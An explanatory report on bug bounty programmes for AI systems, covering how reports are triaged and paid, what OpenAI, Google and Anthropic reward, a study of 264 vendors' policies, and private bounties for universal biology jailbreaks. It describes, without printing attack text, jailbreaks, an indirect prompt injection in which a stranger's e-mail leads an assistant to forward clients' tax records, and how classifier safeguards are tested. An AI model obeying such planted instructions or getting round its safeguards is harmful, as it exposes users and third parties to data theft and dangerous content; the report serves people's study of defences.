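# Bug bounty programmes for AI systems: what they reward, how they shape attention, and whether they divert effort from reliability

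## What is a bug bounty, and what counts as a bug in an AI system?

A bug bounty is a standing offer by an organisation to pay outsiders who report qualifying flaws in its systems. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) lists Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Mozilla and Apple among the companies that run one. The people who look for these flaws usually call themselves security researchers. Some have jobs at other firms, some hunt for bugs full time and some are academics. In 2023 Google paid 632 of them, from 68 countries. In recent years Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have also launched programmes for AI systems.

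Bug bounties were developed for conventional software, where a bug is typically a mistake in code that somebody could exploit and an engineer can fix. A chatbot's wrong answer, or a forbidden answer that a user gets it to give, doesn't fit this definition well.

### The life of a report

Suppose a researcher discovers that an online shop lets one logged-in customer open another customer's invoices. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020), an order from the US cybersecurity agency to federal departments, defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a system, its procedures, its controls or its implementation that "could be exploited or triggered by a threat source". The shop's flaw fits this definition, but whether the researcher is paid for reporting it depends on the programme's published *scope*, the list of products and kinds of flaw for which the shop will or will not pay. She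 may receive nothing for a serious flaw if the product is out of scope.

She writes a report. HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programmes for other organisations, asks in its *Post-Submission Guide* for numbered steps that let a stranger reproduce the flaw and an explanation of what an attacker could realistically do with it. She gets an automatic acknowledgement, and then the report goes to *triage*, where incoming reports are checked, reproduced, graded and routed. An analyst from the platform or the shop follows her steps to see whether the invoices really appear. At Intigriti, a rival platform, the triage team can immediately close a report as a duplicate, as spam or as out of scope, according to its *Submission states & close reasons*. Queues are long enough that the order matters. According to GitLab's *HackerOne Process*, staff at the software company deal with the most severe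 new reports first, then clear away duplicates and invalid reports, then work from the oldest.

Wang and colleagues write that most reports Google receives do not produce any bug for a product team to work on, though one good report can produce several.

A programme pays only for bugs that are new to the company, so it needs a rule for duplicates. HackerOne's *Report States* counts a report as a duplicate if another researcher sent it earlier or the company had already found the flaw itself. The label can also cover several reports that a single fix resolves because they share an underlying cause. If the shop's engineers had already noted the invoice problem, the researcher would earn nothing for reporting it, however sound the work. HackerOne also keeps a reputation score for each researcher, which rises by seven points for a resolved report, falls by five for one with no valid, reproducible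 issue, and falls by ten for spam.

If the report passes review, the company grades its severity and decides on a payment. Google publishes a table of maximum rewards, based on how serious the damage could be and the type of flaw. Its reviewers then set the actual sum, adjusting it for factors such as how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how well the researcher wrote the report. They sometimes revise the sum later. After a researcher known as Brutecat reported a way to expose the e-mail addresses behind YouTube channels, Google regraded the flaw and raised the reward to a total of $10,633, according to TechNadu's *Critical Google Vulnerability Could Have Exposed YouTube Channel Email Addresses*.

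Payment may come before or after the fix. One passage in HackerOne's guide puts it about two weeks after submission, with a warning that the timings are placeholders, and another puts it after the fix. In the invoice case, an engineer fixes the flaw by adding the missing check that an invoice belongs to the person opening it. The researcher may then test again. HackerOne treats a report as resolved when nobody can still reproduce the flaw, and anyone who later finds a way round the fix has to file a new report.

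The last stage is disclosure, when the report is published. Either the researcher or the programme can request this once the report is closed. The programme normally has to agree, but one HackerOne setting makes a resolved report public after 30 days if nobody responds to the request, and another keeps all reports private. A researcher who threatens to publish to get a larger reward breaks HackerOne's code of conduct and can be permanently banned from the platform.

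### Disclosure programmes, red teams and prize contests

A *vulnerability disclosure programme* has the reporting channel and rules of a bounty programme but offers no payment. CISA's directive required US federal agencies to set one up within 180 days and left bounties optional. CISA noted that payment may attract people who would not otherwise look, but may also bring in more reports and more poor ones. A budget-office memorandum from the same day as the directive, which the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* summarises, uses "vulnerability disclosure program" more broadly, to cover unpaid policies, bounties and penetration tests.

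Many AI companies run a bounty or an unpaid disclosure programme, but many have neither. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the reporting channels of 264 firms that sell substantially AI-based products. They found that 40% ran a bounty, 16% ran an unpaid disclosure programme and 36% had no channel that the researchers could find. The remaining 21 firms offered little more than a contact address. A bounty run by an AI company does not necessarily cover AI failures, and only 18% of the firms mentioned AI-specific problems anywhere in their policies.

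In hired *red teaming*, an organisation picks people to attack its own systems, agrees the task with them beforehand and pays them for the engagement, whereas a bounty pays anyone who submits a result. OpenAI keeps a network of outside red-teamers, vetted through an application process. It chooses which of them to commission for each job, and some give as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

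A prize contest sets one task and rewards whoever solves it first or best. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) is a prize contest in this sense, although it is called a bounty. OpenAI took applications from 23 April to 22 June 2026, admitted participants on a rolling basis, and offered the main prize to the first person to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five biological-safety questions. OpenAI could choose to give smaller awards for partial successes. In a standing bounty, participants instead compete to be the first to report each flaw.

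### Safe harbour

Looking for a security flaw can involve much the same acts as exploiting one, and the law does not always distinguish between them. CyberScoop's *DOJ revises computer fraud prosecution standards to ease off ‘good-faith’ research* reported that in 2022 the US Department of Justice directed prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking statute. The policy does not affect civil liability, as JD Supra, a legal news service, pointed out, so a company could still sue.

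A *safe harbour* fills part of this gap. It is an organisation's promise not to take legal action against people who test its systems in good faith. HackerOne considers testing to be in good faith if the tester gains access solely to examine or correct a flaw, works in a way designed to avoid harm, and uses what she learns mainly to make systems safer. Research for the purpose of extortion does not qualify. The promise cannot bind third parties, as GitHub, the code-hosting company, states in its own version, so a tester whose work touches another firm's servers has no assurance from that firm.

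For a time, the legal position was worse for AI systems. Stanford HAI, the university's human-centred AI institute, observed that leading companies' terms of service prohibited outside safety research, so researchers risked account bans or even legal action. In March 2024 its researchers published an open letter, signed by over 350 people, asking for a safe harbour for independent evaluation. HackerOne (2026) launched such a safe harbour on 20 January 2026. It is voluntary and covers work such as probing a model's behaviour or getting past its safety measures. It does not change any programme's scope, so a researcher can have full legal protection for reporting a failure that the programme will not pay for.

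### Four failures of one e-mail assistant

An AI assistant that reads an accountant's e-mail, drafts replies and sends them is an *agent* because it takes actions with tools. The term also covers AI systems that browse the web or run code. The assistant can fail in ways that look similar, since each ends with a message or document going somewhere it should not have gone. These failures differ in who suffers the harm, whether there is an attacker, and whether there is a discrete thing to fix.

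A **jailbreak** is an input by which a user gets a model to produce what its developer has trained or set it to refuse. The accountant, for example, wants to frighten a client who owes her money, so she words her request to get a threatening letter that the assistant would normally refuse to write. The attacker is the user herself, and the harm falls on the client, or on nobody if she was only curious and deletes the letter. The fix is uncertain because the refusal is a learned tendency rather than a specific line of code that can be corrected, and training against one wording may leave others that work. Google has given both points as reasons for not rewarding jailbreaks. Its policy, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, is that a jailbreak only "impacts a user's own session" and that complete mitigation may be infeasible.

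The first of those reasons is weaker than it seems, because what a jailbreak produces can do harm outside the session. A user can send a threatening letter to its target, and instructions for making a pathogen could do far more damage outside the session than in it. For this reason, companies that otherwise show little interest in jailbreaks treat *universal jailbreaks* separately. A universal jailbreak is a single technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of forbidden questions.

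**A third-party prompt injection.** A stranger sends the accountant an e-mail containing text aimed at the assistant, and the assistant forwards her clients' tax records to him. *Third-party prompt injection*, or indirect prompt injection, means text planted by an attacker in a page, e-mail or file that makes someone else's AI system act against that person. Here the attacker is clearly someone other than the user, and the harm falls on the accountant and her clients, though she did nothing except receive mail. The company can block this particular route, for instance by making the assistant ask before it forwards anything to a new address. It is harder to stop the model from following instructions in text it was only supposed to read.

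Companies still tend to treat this as a real bug. Piao and colleagues describe an outcome-based view, in which a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it works through a database or a language model. OpenAI lists third-party prompt injection in a separate safety bounty, which accepts reports of meaningful abuse and safety risks even when they don't amount to a security vulnerability. Unlike the flaw in the invoice story, the hijacking must work at least half the time, according to Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI’s models misbehave and earn a reward*. This *reproducibility threshold*, the share of attempts in which a flaw must recur to qualify for payment, exists because the same text can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next.

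**An ordinary software flaw.** The website that stores the assistant's drafts does not check who is requesting them, so any other customer can read the accountant's unsent letters. The flaw harms her and her clients, the attacker is anyone who exploits it, and the fix is to add the missing check. The model plays no part, so a conventional bounty can cover this flaw without a new rule, as with the invoice flaw, even though the product is labelled as AI.

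A **reliability failure** is a wrong, inconsistent or harmful result in ordinary use, with no attacker involved. For example, the accountant asks the assistant to tell a client how much tax he owes, and it sends him a figure of £41,000 instead of the correct £14,000. The client borrows money to pay, and the error harms both him and the accountant. If the assistant made the number up and stated it as fact, the failure is also a *hallucination*. If it copied a true figure from another client's file, it is still a reliability failure but not a hallucination. There may be a discrete fault, such as a tool that misreads a column, but there may equally be none, and the same request might produce the right figure tomorrow.

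Bounties have most trouble with this last case. In the policies that Piao and colleagues collected, Amazon sets such problems aside as questions of responsible use with "no clear application security impact", and OpenAI argues that problems with a model's behaviour are not standalone flaws that it can fix directly. In the vendors' favour, Piao and colleagues add that nobody expects the maker of a spell-checker to stop it from correcting the spelling in abusive or false sentences. The comparison fits the threatening letter reasonably well, because the accountant wanted the letter, but it fits the tax figure much less well, because the assistant supplied the falsehood itself, which a spell-checker does not do.

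The two failures are treated differently because the leaked drafts involve an attacker and (usually) a specific repair, while the wrong figure has neither. The size of the harm does not explain the difference, since the wrong figure could easily do more harm than the leak. Whether this sorting is harmful depends on how people respond to it. If rewards for finding attacks lead researchers or company staff to spend less time on wrong figures, the result is *diversion*, a fall in effort on one kind of failure caused by rewarding work on another.

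The idea of paying for reports of AI-specific flaws goes back at least to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). In an appendix of open questions, Brundage, Avin and colleagues asked whether existing bounties would extend to AI, whether AI vendors should offer bounties for AI-specific exploits, and whether governments, charities or philanthropists could pay where vendors would not. They also asked what the equivalent of "patching" would be for an AI system.

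## What do AI bug bounties pay for, and what do they leave out?

Suppose the accountant's e-mail assistant came from OpenAI or Google, and somebody reported all four of its failures. They could earn a reward for reporting the planted e-mail that makes the assistant forward her clients' tax records, or the missing check on the website that stores her drafts. They would almost certainly earn nothing for reporting the threatening letter or the wrong tax figure, even though the wrong figure cost the client money.

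### The public reward tables

OpenAI has two public bounties. Its Security Bug Bounty, opened in April 2023, covers conventional flaws in its software. Its Safety Bug Bounty, opened in March 2026, covers ways to make its AI products harm their users or OpenAI.

In November 2026 OpenAI raised the rewards in its security bug bounty programme. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000, according to *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026). The core products include ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the API Platform, which outside developers use to build on OpenAI's models. The maximum base reward for an exceptional critical finding is still $100,000.

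The $172,000 comes from applying three bonuses to that ceiling. OpenAI's example, reported in Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*, starts from $100,000 and multiplies it by 1.30 because the feature is new and by 1.15 because the report is good. A loyalty bonus for a researcher in the top tier raises the total to $171,925, which implies a further 15%. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* gives a more ordinary example, a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The reward for that flaw goes from $6,500 to $51,577, which is $30,000 with the same three bonuses. A newcomer who found the flaw in an old feature and wrote an average report would get at most $30,000, more than four times the old sum.

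The Safety Bug Bounty pays much less. Its maximum reward is $7,500, for reports that identify a severe, consistently reproducible flaw and recommend a remedy, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI (2026) lists three categories of failure it will pay for. The category for agents covers third-party prompt injection, disallowed actions that an agent performs at scale on OpenAI's own website, and other harmful actions if the harm is plausible and material. The other two protect OpenAI more than its users. One covers leaks of its proprietary information, including information about how its models reason, and the other covers ways around its account controls, such as evading a ban.

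Google opened a dedicated AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025. It had previously paid AI rewards through a programme for abuse of Google products, and two Google managers admitted that the scope of those rewards "wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*. The new programme's top base reward is $20,000, which multipliers can raise to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

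Google's rewards depend on the product as well as the flaw, so a flaw in Google Search earns more than the same flaw in NotebookLM, a research assistant. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists what qualifies. Google gives priority to "rogue actions", where its AI does something that clearly harms security, and to leaks of a user's sensitive information. It also pays for convincing phishing attacks that lack Google's usual warning label, for theft of a model's complete parameters, and for manipulating another user's assistant, for instance through a calendar invitation. *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news and so a weaker source, puts the caps at $20,000 for rogue actions, $15,000 for leaks of sensitive data and $5,000 for phishing, model theft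 and manipulation.

The table gives the terms of these three programmes. The exclusions for OpenAI's security programme come from an older copy of its policy, which OpenAI posted on the bounty platform Bugcrowd when the top reward was still $20,000.

| Programme | Terms as of | Top reward | Pays for | Leaves out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | November 2026 (exclusions older) | $30,000 base for a critical flaw in a core product; $100,000 base if exceptional; about $172,000 with bonuses | Security flaws in OpenAI's software and services | Jailbreaks, hallucinations and other problems with the content of answers, unless they have a verifiable effect on security | Pogorelec; OpenAI |
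| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | $7,500 | Hijacked or harmful agents, leaks of proprietary information, ways round account controls | Jailbreaks, and getting round content rules without demonstrable harm | SecurityWeek; OpenAI |
| Google AI Vulnerability Reward Program | October 2025 | $20,000 base; $30,000 with multipliers | Rogue actions, data leaks, phishing, model theft, manipulation of another user's assistant | Jailbreaks and hallucinations | Infosecurity Magazine; *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* |

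Other large companies draw similar lines. Microsoft publishes a separate severity table for AI flaws. Piao and colleagues found that it had revised the AI parts of its policy more often than any other vendor, mostly to adjust grading and payouts. Meta lists factors that reduce a payout and rejects AI problems that a tester cannot reproduce consistently. Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty for generative AI, is an exception because it pays for jailbreaks. OpenAI also pays up to $25,000, and Anthropic up to $35,000, for jailbreaks that defeat their biological safeguards, but only to researchers they admit to separate programmes.

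Companies can also close a programme at short notice. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting reports of flaws in its open-source products because of a surge in automated submissions that were mostly invalid. It told researchers to try its other bounties, as TechRadar's *Google benches open source bug bounty program* reported.

### How OpenAI came to pay for hijacked agents

OpenAI's first bounty, opened in April 2023, offered between $200 and $20,000, according to OpenAI's *Bug Bounty Program*. OpenAI asked researchers not to use it for problems with the model itself, because model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*). It seems to have expected people to miss this, since the Bugcrowd copy of the policy has the words "STOP. READ THIS. DO NOT SKIM OVER IT."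 both before and after the exclusions.

OpenAI's programme excluded jailbreaks, getting the model to say bad things, and getting it to write malicious code. It also excluded hallucinations, but its examples were all cases of the model pretending to do bad things, reveal secrets or be a computer that runs code. OpenAI probably had in mind a researcher who asks for confidential data, gets an invented answer and reports a breach. An ordinary error, such as a wrong tax figure, doesn't match any of these examples, but a broader rule excludes it by putting the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope".

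OpenAI made two exceptions. A problem with the model's answers could qualify if it also had a directly verifiable effect on the security of a covered service, so an injected instruction that exposed somebody's files might have earned a reward even then. OpenAI also said it might, in very limited cases, reward academic research on model safety. It directed all other reports about the model to an unpaid form and said its researchers would use them to improve the model.

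In March 2025 OpenAI raised its maximum bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 (*Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). Piao and colleagues, who followed policies up to August 2025, still classed OpenAI as a "back channel" vendor, one that accepts reports about its AI by a separate route and pays nothing for them.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty of March 2026 ended that exclusion for some failures, including hijacked agents. A flaw outside the listed categories can also earn a reward if it leads directly to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This last condition is close to OpenAI's 2023 requirement that a bug be discrete and fixable. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* reports that, under the rules, the programme pays for bug fixes and cannot reward "general product improvements".

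A hijacked e-mail assistant can pass this test because it has a specific fix, such as requiring confirmation before the assistant forwards a file. An invented tax figure usually fails because the fix would be a model that makes fewer mistakes, which is a general product improvement. The main change between 2023 and 2026 was in the products. Once OpenAI was selling agents that browse and act on a user's behalf, more of the ways a model could go wrong involved an outside attacker, an identifiable victim and a possible fix.

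The scope is still unclear in places. The 50% reproducibility threshold for prompt injections comes from OpenAI's announcement, but *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* quotes programme rules that accept "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the impact is high and the researcher can show that the result was not a fluke. The post argues that 50% is far too demanding, because some attacks could do great damage even if they work only once. It also calls the clause about other user harm too vague to guide anyone's work. This second complaint seems fair, since researchers have to decide what to work on before they know how OpenAI will interpret the clause.

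### What 264 vendors put in their policies

OpenAI and Google are unusual in having an AI bounty. The best evidence on the rest of the industry is the study by Piao and colleagues that supplied the previous section's counts of reporting channels. They compiled a list of 264 companies from the market-research firm Gartner's product lists in nine AI categories. For each company they searched the main bounty platforms, the web, and *security.txt* files, in which a website can name its security contact, and they collected 168 documents in total. The 96 firms with no channel are the 36% mentioned earlier.

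Only 48 firms, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws in their policies, so the detailed findings are based on those 48. The researchers divided the relevant text into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. Two of them independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The first author then labelled the rest. The researchers also compared archived versions of the policies and found 205 AI-related changes since 2018.

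Firms that supply the underlying models paid the most attention to AI flaws, with 48% mentioning them. Only 8% of these firms had no way to report a vulnerability, compared with 68% of data-science platforms.

The researchers found 140 statements in the 48 policies, each saying whether a kind of AI flaw was in or out of scope. The table shows the kinds most relevant to this report.

| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
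|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Acting without authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 | 14% |

Vendors nearly always accept flaws that they describe by the security rule broken, such as one customer reading another's data. They are much less willing to accept flaws in which the model produces bad text. Prompt injection falls in between, which makes sense because the term covers both a stranger hijacking someone's assistant and a user tricking her own.

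These numbers are small. The hallucination figure comes from seven policies, and if one more vendor accepted such reports, the share would rise from 14% to 25%. The row for harmful or insecure output is also hard to interpret because it combines harmful output, such as abusive text, with insecure output, which can be a conventional security problem. Fewer than ten vendors may therefore accept reports of harmful text.

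The paper also contains some inconsistent figures. It gives the share for harmful output as 45% on one page and 42% on another, and for hallucination as both 17% and 14%. The counts support 45% and 14%. These discrepancies don't change the order of the rows, and the gap between unauthorised access and hallucination is too large to result from a counting error.

The study also divides all 264 vendors by their approach. It describes 46 as proactive because they clarify how to report AI flaws, though eight of these are back-channel vendors that offer no reward. Another 103 are restrictive, but only seven of them explicitly refuse AI reports, while the other 96 have no reporting channel. The largest group, with 115 firms, is silent on AI. Silence doesn't necessarily mean refusal, so a researcher has to guess whether a silent firm will pay. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had nothing about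 AI in its policy but had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code.

The researchers could compare rewards at only 33 bounties that accept AI flaws and publish what they pay. Twenty used the same scale for AI and conventional flaws, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No vendor's top AI reward exceeded its top conventional reward. OpenAI's two programmes have since followed the same pattern, as its safety programme pays up to $7,500 and its security programme up to $100,000 before bonuses.

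#### Policies, incidents and research

Piao and colleagues then asked whether vendors invite reports of the problems that actually occur. They used the 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures submitted by journalists, users and researchers. About 320 of these (319 in one passage of the paper) involved vendors in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of those incidents, failures and limitations of AI systems 25%, and misinformation 15%. Attacks on AI systems and a lack of capability or robustness together made up 29%, and privacy breaches 11%.

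Only 5% of vendors accept reports on content safety, the researchers' category for discrimination, toxic content and misinformation, although it accounts for 41% of incidents. Amazon, Meta and Microsoft give a lot of space in their policies to model theft and adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model misjudge them), which account for less than 10% of incidents. OpenAI was involved in 26% of the misinformation cases, more than any other company, and was among the vendors that refused such reports.

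The comparison is suggestive but has weaknesses. The database depends largely on news coverage, and journalists are more likely to report a chatbot's embarrassing falsehood than a data leak that the company fixes quietly or never notices. The researchers acknowledge this bias. Incident counts also don't measure how much harm each case did. The incidents stop at the end of 2024, before agents that act on e-mail and websites were in wide use, so they probably understate the danger that the newer bounties target. Even so, the mismatch is large and in the direction one would expect if vendors wrote their policies around attackers.

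The academic papers that the researchers examined had a similar emphasis to the policies. Most dealt with attacks on models, such as adversarial examples, poisoned training data and model extraction. (The abstract gives 260 papers and the methods section 359.) This emphasis is unsurprising, because all the papers came from four security conferences. Work on unfairness or factual error mostly appears elsewhere, so the study can't show how much academic effort goes into it.

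Academics published the first model-extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor declared such attacks in scope until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for flaws specific to language models. The earliest mention of AI in any of the policies came in December 2018, when Tripadvisor ruled its AI product out of scope. Seven companies changed their AI terms in 2023, and at least twenty did so in 2024. Some vendors may have accepted AI reports under their general rules before they wrote specific ones, so the true delay could be shorter.

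### What the programmes have paid

A bounty's maximum reward is a poor guide to what researchers usually get. On the first day of its bounty in April 2023, OpenAI paid for 14 flaws at an average of $1,287.50, but most of the rewards were between $200 and $300, and a few large ones raised the average (Pringle, 2023, *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’*). By mid-June, more than 4,500 researchers had signed up and OpenAI had accepted 50 flaws at about $786 each, according to The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. Even if each flaw had come from a different person, only about one researcher in ninety would have been paid.

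OpenAI's programme had rewarded 209 flaws by March 2025 (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*) and 409 by March 2026 (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Expands Bug Bounty to Cover AI Abuse and 'Safety' Concerns*). It took almost two years to reward the first 209 and one more year to reward the next 200. A few days later the count was 417, and the average payment over the previous three months was $590.95 (Quinn, *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*), compared with a maximum of $100,000. OpenAI's November 2026 increase should raise the average, since it applies to medium and high findings as well as critical ones, but a typical payment will still be far below the widely reported $172,000.

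Before the increase, the security firm Parameter Labs received $5,000 from OpenAI for a flaw that let the firm read private chats, according to Punto Informatico. The publication described OpenAI's rewards as rather low compared with those of its competitors.

The safety programme has paid out very little. Quinn found two rewarded flaws in its first few days, at an average of $500. The later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, counted six, with a three-month average of $250, the lowest sum the programme pays. If the four additional flaws each earned that minimum, the programme had paid about $2,000 in total. The post gives the programme's starting date as July 2025, but OpenAI announced the public programme on 25 March 2026, so the six awards may cover a few months or nearly a year.

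The post suggests three possible reasons why there are so few. The one it considers most likely is that OpenAI's products are already fairly robust. The others are that too few people know about the programme, or that OpenAI interprets its rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it rejects or its reasons for rejecting them. A low maximum reward could also keep the number down, if people who can hijack an agent prefer to look for flaws that pay better.

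Google has paid more for AI flaws, though they make up a small part of its bug bounty spending. It awarded over $17 million across all its programmes in 2025, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* reported that $350,000 of this came from the new AI programme and that AI-related rewards totalled $890,000. The $890,000 may include rewards from earlier years, so AI accounted for at most about 5% of the 2025 total. The Chrome browser accounted for $3.7 million, and Google's cloud services for almost as much.

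Much of Google's AI bounty money came from a live AI event in Tokyo in April 2025, where invited researchers filed more than 70 reports and earned over $400,000, a little under $6,000 per report. A similar event for Google's cloud services in June produced 130 reports and paid $1.6 million, about twice as much per report. By October 2025, Google said it had paid just over $430,000 in AI rewards since 2023. If that total includes the Tokyo event, the open programme had paid very little for AI flaws in two years.

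### Reading priorities from prices

A reward table shows, to some extent, what a company worries about. Comparisons are safest within a single programme, where the same company sets all the prices. Judging by its table, Google seems to prefer reports of an assistant taking harmful actions to reports of one helping with a phishing attack, and to care more about Search than about NotebookLM. Across the industry, vendors consistently accept reports of data leaks and often refuse reports of hallucinations, which shows what they want to pay outsiders to report.

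But a reward also depends on how hard the flaw is to find. Four vendors pay less for AI flaws than for conventional ones, and Piao and colleagues suggest this may be because AI flaws are easier to find or because the vendors think they have less impact. If almost any user can produce a failure, such as a hallucination, a company doesn't need to offer much for another example, even if the failure does great harm. Rewards for model theft don't seem to match the potential harm either. Google caps them at $5,000, if Particle.news has the figure right, although a complete copy of a leading model would be worth far more than that to a competitor. Google may think that nobody is likely to steal one through a consumer product.

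Comparisons between programmes are less reliable. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI would pay up to $7,500 for a hijacked agent, slightly more than the $6,500 in its own example of a one-click account takeover. Since November it has offered up to $30,000 for the takeover, before bonuses. The reports of the increase concern the security programme. If the safety programme's maximum for a hijacked agent is still $7,500, it is now a quarter of the maximum for the takeover. But OpenAI's two bounty teams can move a report from one programme to the other, so a prompt injection that exposes a customer's data might be paid on the higher scale. The gap is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI now cares less about hijacked agents.

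Bounty prices are least informative about the work a company does itself. *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient* (Hale, 2026) reports that OpenAI had asked a quarter of its developers to find and fix security weaknesses. The company also has a project called Defense Factory, in which engineers use its models to find flaws and test repairs, and it has brought in researchers from Cathedral Systems to probe its defences. The salaries for this work must be far larger than a bounty that usually pays a few hundred dollars per flaw.

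Bounties pay nothing for wrong answers, but that doesn't show how much work a company does to reduce them. OpenAI said it excluded model problems in 2023 because they need "substantial research and a broader approach", which is work for its own staff. A company that pays outsiders nothing for hallucinations could have hundreds of employees working on them, or hardly any.

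## How do jailbreak bounties and prize contests work, and what have they found?

Most public bounties exclude jailbreaks, but Anthropic and OpenAI run private programmes that pay more for a universal jailbreak in biology than Google pays for any AI flaw. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs contests open to almost anyone, where competitors mostly try to make AI agents do something harmful.

### Why companies pay for universal jailbreaks in biology

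Making a biological weapon takes many steps, so one forbidden answer would not get an attacker far, whereas one is enough for somebody who wants a threatening letter. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Constitutional Classifiers* that a model would significantly help a non-expert only if it answered nearly all of their questions, gave detailed and specific answers, and was reliable, since a non-expert can't check the answers. A universal jailbreak would make a model meet all three conditions.

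The Anthropic researchers illustrate the point with a simple model of a multi-step process. They assume that an attacker without a universal jailbreak has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all of them is about 0.6% for ten steps (0.6^10) and 0.004% for twenty. With a universal jailbreak, it would be close to 100% however many steps there were. The researchers don't present these figures as estimates. Real steps aren't independent, and an attacker who gets detailed answers to six of ten steps may get the other four from other sources.

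Universal jailbreaks also suit a bounty better than ordinary ones, partly because the company can more easily repair the safeguard that failed. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* are separate models that screen users' messages and the main model's answers, and block anything a written set of rules forbids. If a jailbreak gets past them, engineers can retrain the classifiers on new examples. A fixed list of forbidden questions also gives testers and the company a clear way to tell whether the safeguard has failed.

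Anthropic had another reason to test its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), its blog post about the same research, explained that the company's safety policy allowed it to release more capable models if it could reduce their risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic hoped the classifiers would do this for models that might help people make weapons.

In July 2025 Anthropic was the only one of seven leading developers paying for universal jailbreaks, according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Google and Meta limited their bounties to other flaws, and the institute found nothing comparable at DeepSeek, xAI or Zhipu AI. OpenAI had given some safety researchers early access to its models but had not announced any payments.

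### How the two private programmes work

Researchers apply to join Anthropic's programme through a form. Anthropic accepts only people with relevant experience, according to *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. It invites those it accepts through HackerOne, and they sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants can tell people that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need permission to reveal any jailbreak (even one that Anthropic has fixed), the questions, the models they tested or the names of other participants.

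She then receives a set of harmful questions about biology and free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model, guarded by the same classifiers as the public version. She may use it only for authorised testing. Free access matters because testers may need thousands of attempts, but it can also be abused. When Anthropic counts attempts, it leaves out anyone whose queries the classifiers refuse 5% of the time or less, since that person may be using the free model for something else.

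A researcher can submit a report to Anthropic's programme at any time. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. The company alone decides what qualifies, and it can keep, use and publish whatever the researcher submits. It also uses the programme to check whether its monitoring detects attacks, and to give people a legitimate way to report jailbreaks that are already public.

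*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic graded reports in its recent tests. A model without safeguards answered each of eight questions, and a language model used those answers to list the points that a full answer should contain. A tester's answer passed if it scored at least half as well as the answer from the model without safeguards. In the latest rounds, Anthropic also multiplied the reward by 1.05 for each additional answer that reached 75%. It cut the rewards for jailbreaks that worked on only a few questions and raised them for universal ones.

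OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contest had a main prize of $25,000 and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex. Entrants had to use a single prompt for all five questions, and it had to work in a new chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI invited biology red-teamers it already trusted, considered new applicants, and required everyone to keep all prompts, answers and findings secret.

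On 9 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into a standing private programme, starting with GPT-5.6. It raised the reward to $50,000 for both that model and GPT-5.5, whose testing ended on 27 July. New applicants give their name, affiliation and experience and sign a non-disclosure agreement. People who applied to the earlier contest don't need to apply again.

OpenAI requires a single prompt that gets all five answers. A tester who got them with five different prompts would not meet this requirement, although the answers would be just as useful to a real attacker. Anthropic asks for a general technique, which leaves more room to adapt the wording to each question. Even so, in a public test in 2025, it classed one winner's jailbreak as only borderline universal, partly because he had to change it substantially for some questions.

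#### The rise in rewards

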